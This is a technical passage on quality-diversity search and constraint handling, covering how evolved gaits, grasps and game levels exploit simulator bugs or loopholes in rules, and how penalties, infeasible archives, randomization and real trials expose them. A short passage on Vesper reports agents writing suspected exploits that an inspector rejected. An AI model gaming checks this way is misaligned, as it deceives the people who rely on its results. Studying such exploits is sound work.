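A more common method in evolutionary computation is to subtract a penalty from the fitness of infeasible solutions. An exploit then holds a cell if its score is still higher after the penalty P:

X(c) − P > H(c)

Suppose the designers of the 25-cell archive have noticed bug A, which lets the robot slide at 0.9 with both feet down. They subtract a fixed penalty from any gait in which the feet slip. Gaits that exploit no bug reach 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 in the four affected cells, and at most 0.5 elsewhere.

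| Penalty | Score of the slide | Cells the slide holds | Result of a search for one optimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 4 | Slide |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 4 | Slide |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | Honest walker |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 3 | Honest walker |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 1 | Honest walker |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0 | Honest walker |

A penalty of 0.5 is enough to reject the exploit in a search that returns one gait, but it leaves the exploit in all four cells of the archive. An archive needs a penalty larger than the largest gap between the exploit and the best honest gait in any cell, which is 0.8 here and 10 under bug B. The designers can't calculate that gap without knowing the best honest gait in every cell. If the search has found no honest gait for a cell, the exploit stays there however large the penalty is.

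Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008), in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, object that nobody knows how to derive the right penalty size from basic principles. A low penalty fills the population with infeasible solutions that score well, and a very high one amounts to rejecting infeasible solutions. Kimbrough and colleagues also object to combining how good a solution is and how badly it breaks the rules into one number.

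### The FI-2Pop algorithm

Their alternative, FI-2Pop, keeps the two judgments apart by evolving two populations, one feasible and one infeasible. It chooses feasible parents by fitness alone and infeasible parents by how little they violate the constraints. Parents breed only within their own population, but the program tests each offspring for feasibility and places it in the matching population, so offspring can end up in a different population from their parents.

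Infeasible parents are useful because the route from one good solution to another may pass through infeasible ones. Suppose a robot's contact force must not exceed 100, and an honest gait needs two changes to become a faster honest gait. Either change alone raises the force to 120, but with both changes the force is 95. If each change has a 1% chance of occurring in a mutation, a search that rejects infeasible gaits needs about 10,000 mutations of the original gait to get both changes at once. A search that can keep a half-changed gait as a parent needs about 50 mutations to get one of the changes and another 100 to add the other.

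Kimbrough and colleagues give another reason. The best solution to a constrained problem often lies at the edge of what the rules allow, such as the cheapest part that is just strong enough. Selection for smaller violations moves the infeasible population towards that edge from outside. This selection does not use fitness, so the infeasible population's feasible offspring tend to differ from the solutions already in the feasible population. If the best solutions lie well within the rules, the infeasible population may only slow the search down.

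They followed one typical run on a test problem with three continuous variables and four yes-or-no variables, where a lower score is better. Each population had 50 members. After 5,000 generations, the run had reached the known optimum of about 4.58. The right combination of yes-or-no settings appeared among the feasible solutions in generation 20 but was soon lost. It reappeared in the infeasible population in generation 26 and stayed there for most of the run. Even in the last hundred generations, infeasible parents produced about three feasible offspring per generation. Because this analysis covers a single problem, it is better evidence of how the method can work than of how often it does.

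### Two populations in each cell

*Talakat* (Khalifa, Lee and colleagues, 2018) combined FI-2Pop with MAP-Elites, under the name constrained MAP-Elites, to generate levels for "bullet hell" games, in which the player dodges huge numbers of projectiles. A level's fitness was how long a computer player survived in it. The archive had three axes with 11 values each: how often the player had to change its movement, how many bullets came near it and how much of the screen the bullets covered.

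To be feasible, a level could not exceed a fixed number of spawners (invisible objects that release bullets or more spawners) and had to have at least ten bullets on screen for more than half of its running time. Without the bullet rule, an empty level would have scored perfectly, since nothing in it could hit the player.

Each cell held up to 50 levels, divided between a feasible and an infeasible population. The search worked as follows.

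1. Pick a random cell and choose a parent from it, favouring those with a high rank. Repeat if the new level needs two parents.
2. Combine two parents (70% of the time) or mutate one (30%).
3. Let the computer player try the new level, which gives its fitness, its descriptor and the result of the constraint tests.
4. Put the level in the feasible or infeasible population of the cell where its descriptor falls.
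5. After 100 new levels, trim any cell that is over capacity, starting with its worst infeasible levels.

Standard FI-2Pop ranks infeasible solutions only by how close they are to being feasible. Khalifa and colleagues instead multiplied the survival score by the share of time with bullets on screen. This pushes levels towards meeting the bullet rule, but it does not directly reward having fewer spawners.

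Khalifa and colleagues ran nine 24-hour searches, with computer players of different reaction speeds and planning times. Searches with fast-reacting players produced levels that demanded more movement, some of which were probably too hard for the slower players. Planning time made no visible difference on the three axes. The researchers had first tried plain MAP-Elites but abandoned it because levels that created millions of spawners in a fraction of a second brought the search almost to a halt. They give no figures for that attempt, so *Talakat* doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping infeasible levels as parents.

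### Rejection against separate populations

*Constrained Novelty Search*, by Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, is a better comparison, although its searches rewarded novelty and had no grid of cells. The searches generated maps for strategy games, and a map was feasible if every player's base had a clear path to every other base and to every resource. Per million random maps, about 30,000 were feasible at the small size, 852 at the medium size and ten at the large size. A search that starts with no feasible maps and discards infeasible ones would need to generate about 100,000 random large maps to find its first feasible one.

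The method closest to rejection gave every infeasible map a novelty score of zero. Another, called FINS, kept infeasible maps in a separate population and ranked them by the share of paths blocked. For example, a map with two bases and four resources has eight paths between bases and resources. If two are blocked and the bases are connected, the map's distance from feasibility is 2/8, or 0.25. A third method, FI2NS, also kept two populations but ranked the infeasible maps by novelty.

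Each method had 50 runs of 100 generations, with 100 maps in total. The table gives the results for large maps when new maps came mainly from combining two parents.

| Treatment of infeasible maps | Runs that found a feasible map | Average generation of the first one | Diversity of the final feasible maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No distinction | 34 of 50 | 54 | 0.00 |
| Novelty set to zero | 7 of 50 | 43 | 0.18 |
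| Separate, ranked by closeness to feasibility (FINS) | 50 of 50 | 9 | 0.36 |
| Separate, ranked by novelty (FI2NS) | 30 of 50 | 61 | 0.29 |

Separating the populations was not enough, since FI2NS found feasible maps in fewer of its runs than the search that did not distinguish feasible from infeasible maps. FINS succeeded because it measured how close infeasible maps were to being feasible. A rule against an exploit should therefore return a quantity where possible, such as the excess force, since a yes or no gives the infeasible population nothing to improve. On medium maps, where feasible ones were easier to find, FI2NS produced the most diverse set.

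The advantage nearly disappeared when new maps came from mutation alone. In those runs, the method that set novelty to zero found feasible large maps all 50 times, and its final diversity on medium maps was 0.567, compared with 0.577 for FINS. Basic MAP-Elites also relies on mutation, so rejecting infeasible solutions may be enough for it unless feasible ones are very rare or lie in separate regions.

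### Rooms for a dungeon

In *Empowering Quality Diversity in Dungeon Design with Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (2019), Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues built the two populations into a tool that suggests rooms while a person draws a dungeon. A dungeon is feasible if a player can reach every open tile from the starting room. The person can change the axes at any time, and the program then sorts the existing rooms into new cells. Each cell holds up to 25 rooms, and feasible rooms never breed directly with infeasible ones.

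*Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues, 2020) tested all 21 pairs of seven axes, such as symmetry and difficulty, for 5,000 generations each. The rooms covered 36% of the range of all seven axes on average, compared with 22% for the tool's earlier search for the highest fitness. Average fitness was only slightly lower, at 0.89 against 0.92. The earlier search stopped producing new rooms after 13 generations. Using all seven axes at once raised coverage to 52%, but average fitness fell to 0.78.

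These figures are evidence for the grid more than for the infeasible population, because the tool's earlier versions already used FI-2Pop.

### Violations as the axes of the archive

An archive can also keep infeasible solutions in the same grid as feasible ones and sort them by the constraints they violate. *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems* (Fioravanzo and Iacca, 2019) gives each constraint its own axis, with five levels from no violation to a violation above 1. Each cell keeps the best solution found for that combination of violations, so the map shows how much a designer would gain by relaxing each constraint.

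They tested this on 18 standard problems, each in two sizes, with 25 runs per problem. Six of the problems had only inequality constraints, which set a limit that a value may not pass. MAP-Elites found feasible solutions to five of these in every run. It did much worse on equality constraints, which require an exact value. In seven of the 18 problems, no run with any of the three settings found a feasible solution, while the best specialized algorithms solved almost all of them. The feasible solutions that MAP-Elites did find were usually far worse than those of the leading algorithm.

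Fioravanzo and Iacca suspect that the search spends too much effort on infeasible solutions. The cell count supports this, since four inequality constraints with five levels each give 625 cells, and only one of them is free of violations. If every cell is full and parents are chosen with equal chance, only one parent in 625 is feasible. The archive also keeps only one feasible solution, so a user who wants alternatives would need to add axes for behaviour.

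### Constraints that are expensive to check

Some constraints take as long to check as the fitness does. Checking whether a wing is strong enough, for instance, may require a simulation that takes minutes. In *Bayesian Quality-Diversity approaches for constrained optimization problems*, Brevault and Balesdent (2023) extended SAIL, the method that searches on a fast approximate model and corrects it with real simulations. They fitted a separate Gaussian process to the fitness, to each descriptor and to each constraint.

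The model's prediction for a constraint has an average g and an uncertainty s, and the design is feasible if the true value is zero or less. The search on the model accepts a design only if its expected violation is below a chosen cap:

expected violation = g × Φ(g/s) + s × φ(g/s)

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value, and φ is the height of the normal curve there. Suppose the model predicts that two designs will each meet a limit with a margin of 1, so g = −1 for both, but s is 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second. Their expected violations are about 0.004 and 0.40, so a cap of 0.05 would admit the first design and exclude the second.

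The cap works against SAIL's bonus for uncertain designs because it excludes those whose feasibility is too uncertain. A stricter cap wastes fewer simulations on infeasible designs, but it may keep the search out of unfamiliar regions that are feasible.

After each round, the program simulates a set of designs. Only those that satisfy the constraints in simulation can enter the real archive, but the infeasible ones still improve the model's estimate of where the limit lies. In the first test, which allowed 160 evaluations and was repeated ten times, this method converged better than MAP-Elites with the same constraint rule. MAP-Elites usually needs many more evaluations than that, so the result applies mainly to problems where only a few evaluations are practical.

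### Rules that miss exploits and rules that delete surprises

A constraint excludes only what its designers specified, so a solution can satisfy its wording and still defeat its purpose. Ten slow bullets in a far corner of the screen would satisfy the rule in *Talakat* without making the level any harder. The 12-centimetre rule for object layouts measures the distance between one point on each object, so two wide objects could meet it and still overlap.

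The dungeon tool has a similar gap. One of its axes, linearity, is high when few paths connect the doors of a room, and Alvarez and colleagues note that a room can score high on it by having no path between its doors. The feasibility rule doesn't always prevent this, because such a room still counts as feasible if the player can reach every tile by going through other rooms.

Keeping infeasible solutions as parents can make this problem worse. Suppose designers limit contact force to stop bug B, but a force just under the limit still earns a small bonus. An infeasible population ranked by closeness to the limit will gather just above it, and many of its feasible offspring will land just below it, where the exploit still works. Searching near the limit helps FI-2Pop find good designs, but it also helps it find exploits. A limit on force, like the force axis, fails if the simulator records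 the force wrongly, as Feldt's did.

A rule can also be too strict. Requiring the robot's body to stay upright would stop many falling and flipping exploits, but it would also have rejected the hexapod that walked on its elbows and left its cell empty. A separate infeasible archive could have kept that hexapod, and someone who looked there could have decided that the rule was too strict.

### Infeasible solutions as a record of exploits

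Designers could also use an infeasible archive to see which exploits the search has found. If the two archives have the same axes, a designer can compare them cell by cell. Under bug B, the infeasible solution in each cell would score about 10 more than the feasible one, which would show that the rule was blocking a serious exploit. A cell with only infeasible solutions would also be worth checking, because the search has not filled it without breaking a rule.

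Standard FI-2Pop ranking is poorly suited to recording exploits because it favours the mildest violations and ignores fitness, so it tends to discard the strongest exploits. A designer who wants a record should also save the highest-scoring infeasible solution in each cell. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes a version of constrained MAP-Elites with two separate archives, which need not have the same descriptors. The infeasible archive could be sorted by which rule a solution breaks and by how much, as in Fioravanzo and Iacca's grid.

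Kimbrough and colleagues studied their infeasible population in this way, but they were looking for worthwhile trade-offs. In generation 236, they found an infeasible solution with a score of 4.47, better than the feasible optimum of 4.58. It broke one constraint, with a value of 4.87 against a limit of 4.64. They suggest that a decision-maker compare the gain with the cost of relaxing the limit, and counted hundreds or even thousands of such opportunities in a single run. Someone looking for exploits would start with the same comparison and then check whether the better score was real.

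The closest example involving exploits is Vesper, where Ishibashi and colleagues counted the programs that the inspector rejected. This count showed how often the agents wrote suspected exploits, which the accepted programs alone could not have shown. Such a record misses any exploits that no rule or inspector caught, and these remain in the feasible archive among the legitimate solutions.

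## Screening simulated controllers before they run on a real robot

A constraint removes only the exploits its designers thought of, but a trial on a real robot exposes any controller that depends on a simulator bug, even an unknown one. Building a whole archive from real trials can take too long, though. Cully and colleagues simulated 40 million five-second walks to build one archive of gaits, which would have taken a real robot more than six years of continuous walking. Engineers therefore usually evolve a repertoire (an archive of robot behaviours kept for later use) in simulation, and then have to find out which of its controllers work on the robot.

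The reality gap is the difference between a controller's performance in simulation and on the robot. In *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, Cully and Mouret (2013) cite a gait that Koos, Mouret and Doncieux evolved for a four-legged robot entirely in simulation. The simulated robot covered 1.29 metres in ten seconds, but the real one covered only 0.41 metres with the same controller.

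### Why elites do worse on the robot

Even a simulator that is right on average produces overrated elites. Suppose 100 gaits compete for a cell on speed, and the simulator's errors differ from gait to gait but average zero. As with lucky scores, the winner tends to be a gait whose speed the simulator overestimates.

| Standard deviation of the simulator's errors | Simulated speed of the elite | Its real speed |
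| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.41 |

A less accurate simulator produces elites that are faster in simulation but slower on the real robot. Re-testing them in simulation does not help, because the simulator makes the same error for the same gait every time.

Exploits are most common in cells that are hard to reach. Cully and Mouret evolved gaits for a six-legged robot and sorted them by where the robot stood after three seconds. Fitness measured how closely the robot's body pointed along its path at the end. In runs that used only simulation, most of the gaits for points close beside the robot's starting position exploited inaccuracies in the simulator to make movements impossible on a real robot. Other gaits could hardly reach these cells, because doing so takes a tighter curve than the controllers' settings allowed. The simulator error affected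 the gaits' descriptors as well as their scores, so it also raised coverage.

### Bugs, model errors and fragile behaviour

A controller can fail on the robot because it exploited a simulator bug, such as the one that powered Cheney's vibrating creatures. It can also fail because of ordinary model error, for example if the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one. Or it can fail because it is fragile, meaning it works only under almost exactly the right conditions.

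In *Domain Randomization for Sim2real Transfer of Automatically Generated Grasping Datasets*, Huber, Hélénon and colleagues (2023) found all of these problems in one large test. They used three QD algorithms to generate ways for robot arms to reach for and pick up 32 objects, including a mug, a hammer and a strawberry. They then ran 7,183 of these grasps on three real robots. Every grasp had worked in simulation, but only 34% worked in reality.

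In some failed grasps, the simulated gripper had exploited a bug by pushing into the solid part of an object and lifting it from inside. Others slipped because the simulator used one set of friction values for each object, although real objects often have several surface textures. Others were too fragile. Some cases are harder to classify. The simulated padlock was so crude that the arm grasped a part the real one does not have. Other grasps pushed up one side of an object and caught it in the air, which worked only because the simulator had the object's mass distribution wrong.

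The repair depends on the cause. Engineers have to fix a simulator bug, but they can reduce model error by measuring the robot and its surroundings more carefully. A fragile controller needs replacing even if the simulator is accurate. A few further tests can help separate the causes, and the table shows the results one would typically expect.

| Cause of failure | Same simulator, conditions slightly varied | Simulator with different contact physics | Repeated trials on the robot |
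| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploited bug | Works | Usually fails | Fails every time |
| Model error, such as wrong friction | Works unless the variation reaches the real value | Works if it has the same wrong value | Falls short by a similar amount each time |
| Fragile behaviour | Often fails | Often fails | Works in some trials |

Huber and colleagues identified causes by looking at failed grasps, but they do not say how many failures each cause produced, so the 34% success rate can't be used to tell how common exploits were. Cully and Mouret measured the distance between the final positions of the simulated and real robots, and any of the three causes can produce such a distance.

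### Predicting the gap from a few trials

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux's transferability approach uses a few real trials to steer the search away from controllers that the simulator misjudges.

1. At intervals during the search, run one controller on the robot and measure how far its behaviour differs from the simulation.
2. Fit a model that predicts this difference from features of the simulated behaviour.
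3. Use the model to predict the difference for every controller that has not run on the robot.
4. Search for controllers that have both a high simulated fitness and a small predicted difference.

With this method, the four-legged robot walked 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality. The simulated walk was 8% shorter than without it, but the real walk was 2.7 times as long. The search used 200,000 simulations and 11 trials on the robot.

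The approach can steer the search away from an exploit nobody has recognized, as long as the robot has tried something similar. It also depends on the features the model receives. In Cully and Mouret's version, these recorded whether each foot was touching the ground at each moment of the simulation, so the model could not detect an exploit that changed only the contact force.

### A walking repertoire from 60 trials

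Cully and Mouret built the approach into a repertoire algorithm, TBR-Evolution. It rewards a gait for ending somewhere new and for having better fitness and a smaller predicted gap than the 15 gaits that end nearest to it.

The algorithm also changes the replacement rule. When two gaits end at nearly the same point, it compares only their predicted gaps until the gap is within a set limit, then compares their fitness. For example, if the limit is 10 centimetres, an exploit might end with its body 1 degree off its path and have a predicted gap of 40 centimetres, while an ordinary gait is 5 degrees off with a predicted gap of 8 centimetres. Plain MAP-Elites would keep the exploit, but TBR-Evolution keeps the ordinary gait. A later gait with an error of 3 degrees and a predicted gap of 9 centimetres could replace it, but the exploit could not return unless the model's prediction for it changed.

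Cully and Mouret ran the algorithm five times. Each run took about two and a half hours and included 60 three-second trials on the robot, a total of three minutes of walking. The median repertoire held 375 gaits. To check them, they divided the area around the robot into 30 regions and, for each region, ran the gait with the smallest predicted gap between simulation and reality. The robot ended a median of 13.5 centimetres from where the simulation had predicted.

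That is a considerable error, because the regions lay only 20 to 60 centimetres from the starting point. Cully and Mouret attribute part of it to the robot's loose joints and to the camera system that measured its position. A planner can also correct for such errors by choosing the next gait from where the robot ended up. It is more worrying that every run had outliers, which were gaits with very large gaps in regions where the model predicted badly.

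For comparison, they used the transferability approach to evolve one gait for one target point. With 20 real trials for a single gait, the median error fell to 4.5 centimetres. Sixty trials are therefore enough for either three accurate gaits or a repertoire of less accurate ones.

The model predicted a gap of less than 15 centimetres for a median of 217 gaits per repertoire. Over half of the gaits tested had a gap that small, so Cully and Mouret estimate that 100 to 150 gaits in a typical repertoire are usable. Their estimate may be optimistic, since they tested only the most promising gait in each region.

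The predictions also show where the repertoire is unreliable. In Cully and Mouret's experiment, the model marked the edges of the reachable area and a few patches inside it as doubtful. A user can avoid those cells or run the next real trials there.

### Grasps in randomized simulations

Domain randomization needs no real trials during the search. The program runs each controller in many simulations that differ slightly from one another, and prefers controllers that work in most of them. Huber and colleagues ran each grasp 100 times and used the share of successes as its robustness:

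robustness = successful simulations / 100

They varied the object's position, the arm's joint positions and two kinds of friction. Too little variation exposes nothing, and too much makes every grasp fail. They shifted objects with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, the measured error of their vision system, and also based the joint variation on measurements. They set the friction range by hand, from the value used to generate the grasps up to four times that value, so they never tested lower values.

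Robust grasps were more likely to work on the real robots, but the correlation was weak. It averaged 0.27, which explains only about 7% of the variation in success. Robustness was still useful for choosing among many grasps, as the results for one of the robots, a Franka arm, show.

| Grasps tested on the Franka arm | Share that worked |
| --- | --- |
| Five least robust | 38% |
| Chosen without regard to robustness | 44% |
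| Five most robust | 60% |
| Five most robust after a second search for robustness | 84% |

For the last row, Huber and colleagues ran MAP-Elites a second time, starting from the grasps they already had and using robustness as the fitness. Their best grasps survived nearly every variation in simulation. About one in six still failed on the real arm, presumably because of something the simulations did not vary, or did not vary enough.

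Repeating a simulation may not expose an exploited bug, because a simulator that lets a gripper pass into a solid object does so in all 100 simulations. Huber and colleagues found that robustness separated good grasps from bad ones more reliably for a five-fingered hand than for two-fingered grippers. They suspect that the simulator's contact model overrates grasps that pinch an object from opposite sides. Varying the distribution of mass might catch the grasps that toss an object into the air, but they consider doing this realistically an open problem.

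The 84% figure applies only to the most robust grasps in the repertoire. A user who needs a particular grasp, such as one that leaves a mug's handle free, may have to pick a less robust one. Huber and colleagues also suggest keeping the fragile grasps, because they show roboticists where the simulator is weakest.

Randomization is now also routine outside QD. *Teaching a Robot Dog New Tricks* (2026) describes a four-legged Unitree B1 robot that learned several skills by reinforcement learning and imitation. During training, the simulator added sensor noise, delays and random pushes. The real robot then crawled under obstacles, opened doors and dug up the ground in tests on concrete, grass and loose dirt. These demonstrations show that the skills can work on hardware, but they do not provide a success rate to compare with that of the grasps.

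### A second simulator and physical limits

A second simulator can catch an exploit that randomization misses if it handles the relevant physics differently. A gripper that slips inside an object in one simulator may collide with it in another. This check also requires no real trials. It misses errors that the two simulators share, such as a wrong mass entered into both. As with the image classifiers, the second simulator works best when the search doesn't use it.

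*AGILE* (2026), a set of tools for training humanoid robots, uses the simulator MuJoCo to measure how accurately trained controllers follow commands before they run on a real robot. The main problems during development were inaccurate models of motors and contacts, and aggressive controllers that demanded movements real motors could not follow. Randomization and penalties on extreme movements dealt with both, and all five trained tasks worked on hardware. The developers had no motion-capture system, so they judged the real robots by demonstration and could not measure the gap between simulation and hardware.

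Limits on force or joint speed catch exploits that require something no motor or floor could do, such as the twitching that propelled Sims's swimmers. Engineers can often take such limits from a motor's specifications without running the robot. Chatzilygeroudis, Tsakonas and Vrahatis (2023), in *Evolving Dynamic Locomotion Policies in Minutes*, built force limits into a very simple simulator that treats a walking robot as one rigid body with weightless legs. A neural network chooses the force at each foot. A foot in the air exerts no force, and a foot on the ground can push but not pull. The sideways force along each direction of the ground also has a limit:

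sideways force ≤ μ × force pressing the foot down

where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.7, a foot pressing down with 100 newtons can push sideways with at most 70, so it cannot gain speed from grip that the floor would not provide.

These rules allow other exploits. They set no maximum for the downward force, so a foot that presses down unrealistically hard may also push sideways unrealistically hard. Weightless legs can also swing at any speed without effort. The second stage of the method could expose some of these faults. Chatzilygeroudis and his co-authors used MAP-Elites to evolve gaits for 180 directions, calculated the joint positions for each movement and replayed them in a more realistic simulator. Their transfer results are preliminary and come from simulation, so they do not show how many of the gaits would work on a real robot.

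### Evolved legs built from LEGO

A simulator can also mislead a search by leaving something out. In *Evolution of linkages for prototyping of linkage based robots*, Norstein, Ellefsen and colleagues (2023) evolved legs made of connected beams, in which one motor moves the foot around a fixed path. Their simulator calculated the path in two dimensions and ignored the robot's weight, the stiffness of the beams and collisions between beams.

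The researchers tried two fitness measures. One rewarded long steps and high leg lift, and the search exploited it by making the legs bigger. Nearly every search method tried with this measure produced legs too large to build successfully. The simulator had calculated the steps correctly, but nothing in it penalized large legs. The other measure rewarded a foot path close to a D shape lying on its flat side, which fixed the size of the step and gave more practical legs.

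Norstein and colleagues ran MAP-Elites with this second measure and four different sets of axes. For each set, they built a six-legged robot from LEGO beams using the leg with the best fitness, then tried to improve the robot with a different leg from the same archive. The table shows how far each robot walked in ten seconds, averaged over five trials on each floor.

| Axes of the archive | Best leg, flat floor | Best leg, carpet | Second leg, flat floor | Second leg, carpet |
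| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Width and height of the foot's path | 73.6 cm | 63.6 cm | Could not walk | Could not walk |
| Beam length and leg lift | Could not walk | Could not walk | 40.4 cm | 48.0 cm |
| Four features of the leg's structure | 39.4 cm | 39.6 cm | 77.6 cm | 39.0 cm |
| Learned from the paths | 61.8 cm | 59.4 cm | 51.0 cm | 50.0 cm |

Six of the eight robots walked. The other two had legs too long and frail to carry the frame. The cause of failure is unusually clear here because the builders could see the legs give way and knew that the simulator left out weight. Randomizing the foot's path could not have revealed that omission.

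The best leg from the archive with a beam-length axis failed because it was too long, but the team used that axis to find a shorter one, and the robot walked with the replacement. In the archive sorted by path width and height, nearly all the legs worth building were crowded into one part of the map. The team's second choice from that archive had a larger path with a much higher lift, and the robot could not walk. Eight robots are too few to rank the axes by speed, and the team probably got better at building legs as they went. The result does support the narrower claim that an axis for a property the simulator ignores can keep buildable designs in the archive until someone tests them.

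### Exploits that also work on the robot

Running the search on the robot itself avoids the simulator. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) used a QD method called URSA to learn a range of walking behaviours on a real Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. A search like MAP-Elites would need far too many trials, so URSA learns a model of the robot from its experience and trains controllers in that model. As with surrogates, a controller can exploit the model's errors until new experience on the robot corrects them. When the researchers tested the finished repertoire on damaged robots, URSA outperformed the comparison methods in three of five real scenarios.

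Real trials expose exploits of the simulator, but an exploit of the score can work just as well on the robot. Sims's tall bodies that earned their speed by falling over would also have fallen over in a laboratory. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) reports a more recent case, in which researchers rewarded a simulated A1 for learning skills that differed from one another. One version of the reward rose fastest, but most of the skills it produced were just standing still in different poses. Standing still should transfer well to a real robot, so screening only for a small reality gap would have approved these skills. The researchers got varied movement by judging diversity separately for the body's speed, its tilt and its joints, and then ran the learned skills on a real A1.

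An archive's axes can confine the exploit of standing still to one cell. In *Combining MAP-Elites and Incremental Evolution to Generate Gaits for a Mammalian Quadruped*, Nordmoen, Ellefsen and Glette evolved gaits for a simulated four-legged robot, using a fitness function that rewarded staying upright with little rocking. A robot can do both by standing still, but the archive sorted gaits by speed and rate of turning, so a motionless robot could take only the cell for no movement. The researchers left tests on the real robot to later work.

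## Damage recovery by falling back on other entries in the archive

No test before deployment covers everything that can go wrong with a robot. A leg may break, or a gait may turn out to depend on a simulator bug that nobody noticed. A robot that carries its whole archive of gaits can then try others until one works.

Cully and colleagues built their archive of about 13,000 hexapod gaits to help a damaged robot recover. Their method, Intelligent Trial and Error, compares a gait's speed on the robot with its speed in simulation, without diagnosing the damage. Damage and simulator exploits can both make a gait slower on the robot than in simulation, so the method also moves a robot away from gaits that scored too high in simulation.

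### How one trial corrects many predictions

The search starts when the robot's speed drops by an amount set by the user. At first, the robot uses every simulated speed in the archive as a prediction of the real speed.

1. Choose the gait with the highest predicted speed plus a small bonus for uncertainty.
2. Run it for five seconds and measure how far the robot moves.
3. Correct the prediction for that gait and, by smaller amounts, for gaits with similar descriptors.
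4. Stop if the fastest gait tried so far reaches at least 90% of the highest current prediction in the archive. Otherwise return to step 1.

The corrections come from a Gaussian process, the kind of model that SAIL uses, but here it models the simulator's error instead of the speed itself. The predicted speed of gait x is

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹ (measured speeds − simulated speeds)

P(x) is the gait's simulated speed, and k lists its correlation with each gait tried so far. K contains the correlations among the tried gaits, plus a small allowance for measurement noise. It keeps trials of two similar gaits from counting as independent evidence. After a single trial of gait A, the formula is approximately

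μ(x) = P(x) + k × (measured speed of A − simulated speed of A)

Suppose gait A has a predicted speed of 0.32 metres per second but reaches only 0.05 on the robot, an error of −0.27. The table shows what happens to a neighbouring gait and a distant one.

| Gait | Correlation with A | Prediction before | Prediction after | With uncertainty bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
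| Neighbour | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Distant gait | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The robot tries the distant gait next. If that gait reaches 0.25, no remaining prediction is high enough to justify another trial, and the search stops.

The correlation between two gaits depends only on the distance between their foot-contact descriptors. With the settings Cully and colleagues chose, two gaits have a correlation of 0.75 if they differ only in one foot's contact time, by 25 percentage points. If one foot is always down in one gait and never down in the other, the correlation is at most 0.06. A trial noticeably changes the predictions for about 10% of the archive. A wider influence would make the search faster, but it might rule out good gaits that the robot has not tried.

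### Results on a hexapod and an arm

Cully and colleagues tested the method on a real hexapod in six conditions. They ran it five times in each condition with each of eight archives, for a total of 240 runs. They compared it with a standard hand-designed gait in which two sets of three legs take turns. The table gives median speeds in metres per second.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by trial and error |
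| --- | --- | --- |
| No damage | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of unrepaired damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and eight trials. The undamaged robot needed three. Only two of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials without meeting the 90% rule. When the robot had lost its left middle leg, predicted performance fell sharply across large parts of the archive. Many of the remaining good gaits were in cells for gaits that hardly used that leg.

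The second robot was an arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. Cully and colleagues damaged the arm in 14 ways, by jamming joints at 45 degrees, shifting them by 45 degrees or both, and tested each condition with 15 archives. Each archive sorted arm postures by the position of the gripper. In 12 of the conditions, the arm got within 5 centimetres of the centre of the bin in every run. In the other two, it did so in 60% and 80% of runs.

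Those two conditions show the method's main limit. The archive did not contain the postures that would have worked on the damaged arm, because they were too different from those on the intact arm. Cully and colleagues attribute this to the simple descriptor, which recorded where the gripper ended up but not how the arm was bent.

### Search without the archive

Cully and colleagues tested how much the archive contributes by comparing their method with five variants on a simulated hexapod that had lost one leg. They ran each variant 480 times. The table gives the median speed of the best gait found.

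| Search method | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligent Trial and Error | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random choices from the archive | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian process on the archive, without its predictions | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Local search within the archive | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian process on the 36 controller settings, no archive | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Local search on the 36 controller settings, no archive | 0.02 | 0.06 |

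Neither of the two searches that ran without the archive found a working gait in 17 trials. Choosing gaits at random from the archive worked surprisingly well, so most of the benefit comes from having thousands of good and varied gaits. The predictions and corrections add a smaller but clear improvement.

The choice of axes made little difference on this robot. Cully and colleagues tried ten other hand-picked descriptors, such as energy use and body tilt, and random mixtures of features. After 17 trials, the median speed with each was within 17% of the result for foot contact.

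These comparisons provide no evidence about exploits because the damaged robot ran in the same simulator that had produced the archive, so a gait that exploited a simulator bug would have kept its advantage. The arm experiment provides better evidence because it used the real robot. In that experiment, a search without an archive usually failed to reach the bin within its 31 trials.

### What a failed trial does to an exploit

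Suppose gait A in the first example reached 0.32 in simulation by exploiting a bug. One real trial lowers its prediction to 0.05, even if nobody knows the bug exists. The trial also lowers the predictions for neighbouring gaits, which helps if they are mutated copies that use the same bug. The search tries the gaits with the highest predictions first, so the most overrated exploits tend to fail early. However, Cully and colleagues did not sort their failed trials by cause, so their results don't show how many exploits were rejected this way.

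A failed trial lowers the predicted performance only of gaits with similar descriptors, whether or not they use the bug. An exploit in a distant cell therefore keeps its high prediction until the robot tries it or something near it, while a nearby gait that doesn't use the bug loses its good prediction although nothing is wrong with it.

The invented archive of 25 cells shows how harmful this can be. Under bug A, four cells hold a slide with a recorded speed of 0.9, and the best honest walker, with a speed of 0.5, is nearby. Suppose the robot tries the slide whose feet are each down 75% of the time and doesn't move. With the hexapod's settings, the best walker has a correlation of 0.59 with that slide, so its predicted speed drops from 0.5 to about −0.03. The predicted speed of an honest gait on the far side of the grid drops only from 0.3 to 0.17.

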